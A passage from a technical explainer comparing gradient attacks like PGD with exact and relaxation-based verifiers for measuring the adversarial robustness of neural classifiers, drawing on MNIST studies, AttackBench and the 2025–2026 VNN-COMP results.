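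We can bound robust accuracy on a whole test set in the same way. For the fully connected network in the table above, the solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of digits (including those the network misreads without an attack) and proved robustness for 69.19%. It ran out of time on the other 16.45%, so the exact robust accuracy is between 69.19% and 85.64%.

### How often does PGD miss an adversarial example?

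For several MNIST networks, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues determined for every test digit whether any allowed perturbation would make the network misclassify it. The table compares the exact error rate under attack with the rate PGD found. The last column is calculated from their figures and excludes digits the network misclassified without an attack.

| Network | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable digits missed by PGD |
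|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Each convolutional network had trained for robustness at its own budget, so the rising miss rate reflects different networks as well as larger budgets.

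To see which digits PGD missed, they grouped the vulnerable ones by the exact size of their minimal perturbation and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimal perturbation was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that size approached ε. When the minimal perturbation is almost as large as ε, the adversarial examples tend to occupy a smaller part of the allowed region, and gradient steps lead to them from fewer starting points.

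Tjeng and colleagues point out that a trainer could make a model look safer than it is by pushing the minimal perturbations to just below ε, where PGD often misses them. The model would still not be robust at ε.

More restarts find some of the missed adversarial examples, but not all. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 for which PGD found no adversarial example at ε = 0.1, even with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same bound that made the small convolutional network classify the digit as a 2. This is a single example, so it doesn't establish how often PGD fails this way.

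### How much longer than necessary are the perturbations?

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much larger an attack's perturbations were than the smallest that would succeed. The MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97%. The researchers tried to make the network give each of 10 digits each of the 9 other labels, which gave 90 cases for each combination of network and norm. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the perturbation's size plus a penalty for missing the target label, to get a starting upper bound on the smallest successful size. They then used the Reluplex solver to repeatedly halve the interval between the largest size proved safe and the smallest known to succeed, until the interval was narrower than 0.001.

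| Training | Norm | Cases solved, of 90 | Mean size from attack | Mean minimal size | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six solved cases are too few to say much about ℓ1 on the ordinary network. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 on the 38 solved ℓ∞ cases and 0.063 on all 90, so the solved cases are not typical.

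An attack whose perturbations are on average about 12% longer than the minimum can still miss many adversarial examples at a fixed budget. If an attack always needs 12% more than the minimum, it fails on every input whose minimal perturbation has a length between about 0.89ε and ε. Robust training may leave many inputs in that range, which would help explain why Tjeng and colleagues found high miss rates even though these excesses are small.

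In many cases, the minimal perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For one digit on the PGD-trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target label. For most of those labels, the attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent found the minimal example when Carlini and colleagues first took a small step towards it, but random first steps helped little.

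The exact distances also help show whether adversarial training makes a network more robust or only masks the gradient that the attack uses. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that the solver finished for both networks, training with PGD raised the average minimal perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165. The training therefore did improve robustness on average, at least on this tiny network, although the minimal perturbation shrank in 7 of the 35 cases.

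### Current verifiers

Reluplex was built for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and some of the original proofs took days. Three verifiers in the 2026 competition solved all 186 tasks on those networks, with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

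α,β-CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines, passes the resulting bounds through the network on a graphics processor, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. For most tasks, it does this without sending its relaxations to a general linear-programming solver. It uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes of the lines, so gradients help to find proofs as well as attacks.

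One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, so its results help compare attacks with complete verifiers. The middle columns below compare the number of counterexamples PGD found with the most that any one tool found, and the last two compare proofs.

| Benchmark | Most counterexamples by one tool | Found by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
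|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 662 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| Small images, three datasets | 127 | 126 | 25 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 127 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39 | 35 | 139 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 | 139 | 54 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 | 14 | 11 |

PGD found nearly all the known counterexamples on the image and sentence tasks. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark's designers deliberately kept some pictures with adversarial examples, which an attack had probably already found. They also removed the pictures that simple linear bounds could verify, which helps explain the zero in the last column. α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 tasks unsolved, so there may be counterexamples that nobody has found.

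PGD did worse on the aircraft networks even though they have only five inputs. Many of those tasks cover a large part of the input space, so a gradient at one point gives little guidance. SoundnessBench deliberately includes counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find.

A set of small vision transformers gives better evidence for PGD. The designers removed every CIFAR-10 picture on which PGD succeeded at ε = 1/255 with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, as well as those that were easy to verify. No tool found an adversarial example for any of the remaining 200 tasks, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them robust.

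### Ranking attacks without an exact answer

Exact distances are unavailable for most large models, so researchers compare attacks with one another. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They gave every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and recorded the smallest successful perturbation it found for each picture.

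Their benchmark for each picture is the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found, d*. Let ε₀ be the largest d* in the test set, and let d be the size that the attack under test needed. Their score, which they define through areas under curves of accuracy against budget, amounts to

the sum of max(0, ε₀ − d) over all pictures, divided by the sum of (ε₀ − d*).

If the best known sizes for two pictures are 1 and 3, an attack that needs 1.5 and 3.3 scores 1.5/2 = 0.75 with ε₀ = 3. An attack that matches the best known size on every picture scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final ranking averages the score over several models.

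Only a few attacks consistently outperformed the others. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the code they tested. A weak result may therefore be due more to the software than to the method.

An attack can score 1 without finding the true minimum. If every gradient attack starts in the same wrong direction, as happened for some digits in the exact comparison, they can all miss the nearest adversarial example and still score well.

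### Cost and network size

An attack needs only gradients, so it can run on almost any trainable network. Verification takes longer, and its running time varies much more from one input to the next.

| Method | What it gives | Cost per input | Example of a large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Upper bound if it succeeds | 1 gradient | Almost any differentiable model |
| PGD, 200 steps and 10 starts | Upper bound if it succeeds | 2,000 gradients | Almost any differentiable model |
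| Interval arithmetic | Lower bound | About 2 forward passes | Residual network for 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures |
| Mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues | Exact answer if it finishes | 3.5 to 312 seconds on average | 107,496 ReLUs |
| α,β-CROWN in 2026 | Exact answer if it finishes | Up to 1,000 seconds in the largest test | 138 million parameters |

The largest network in the last row is VGG-16, which takes 150,528 input numbers. The competition set 18 tasks on it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Some of these tasks let only a single pixel change, so they don't show that the verifier can handle every attack on a network this large. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsolved.

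### When is an approximate answer enough?

An approximate attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. Anyone can check a successful perturbation with one forward pass, and it does not matter whether a shorter one exists. If PGD cuts accuracy to 5%, the exact worst-case accuracy is at most 5%.

A lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation is enough to prove robustness. If a relaxation shows that no perturbation smaller than 0.12 changes the model's prediction, the model is robust at a budget of 0.10, even if the true minimum is 0.30. A failed attack does not prove robustness, however many steps and restarts it used. Exact search is needed only when the attack fails and the relaxation is too loose to give a proof.

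Estimates can also be too rough to compare two models. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 pictures each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks unsolved. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, it proved 66.04% of pictures robust and left 6.58% undecided, so the exact robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, it proved 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided, which gives a range of 60.28% to 74.61%. The ranges overlap, so either network could be the more robust one.

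Certified accuracy remains low at larger budgets. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of Kaulen's networks reached 35.49%, only about 3.5 points above the best result of Gowal and colleagues in 2018. Networks trained with PGD keep about 50% accuracy under strong attacks at the same budget, but that figure is only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. Proving how much of it holds against every perturbation within the budget is much harder.

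A verifier's proof depends on its code and arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so an input very close to the decision boundary can get different labels from different software. The competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the verifier NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. It accepts a claim of robustness unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The verifier ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer tasks as proved and received full marks, although no other tool could confirm more than 123.
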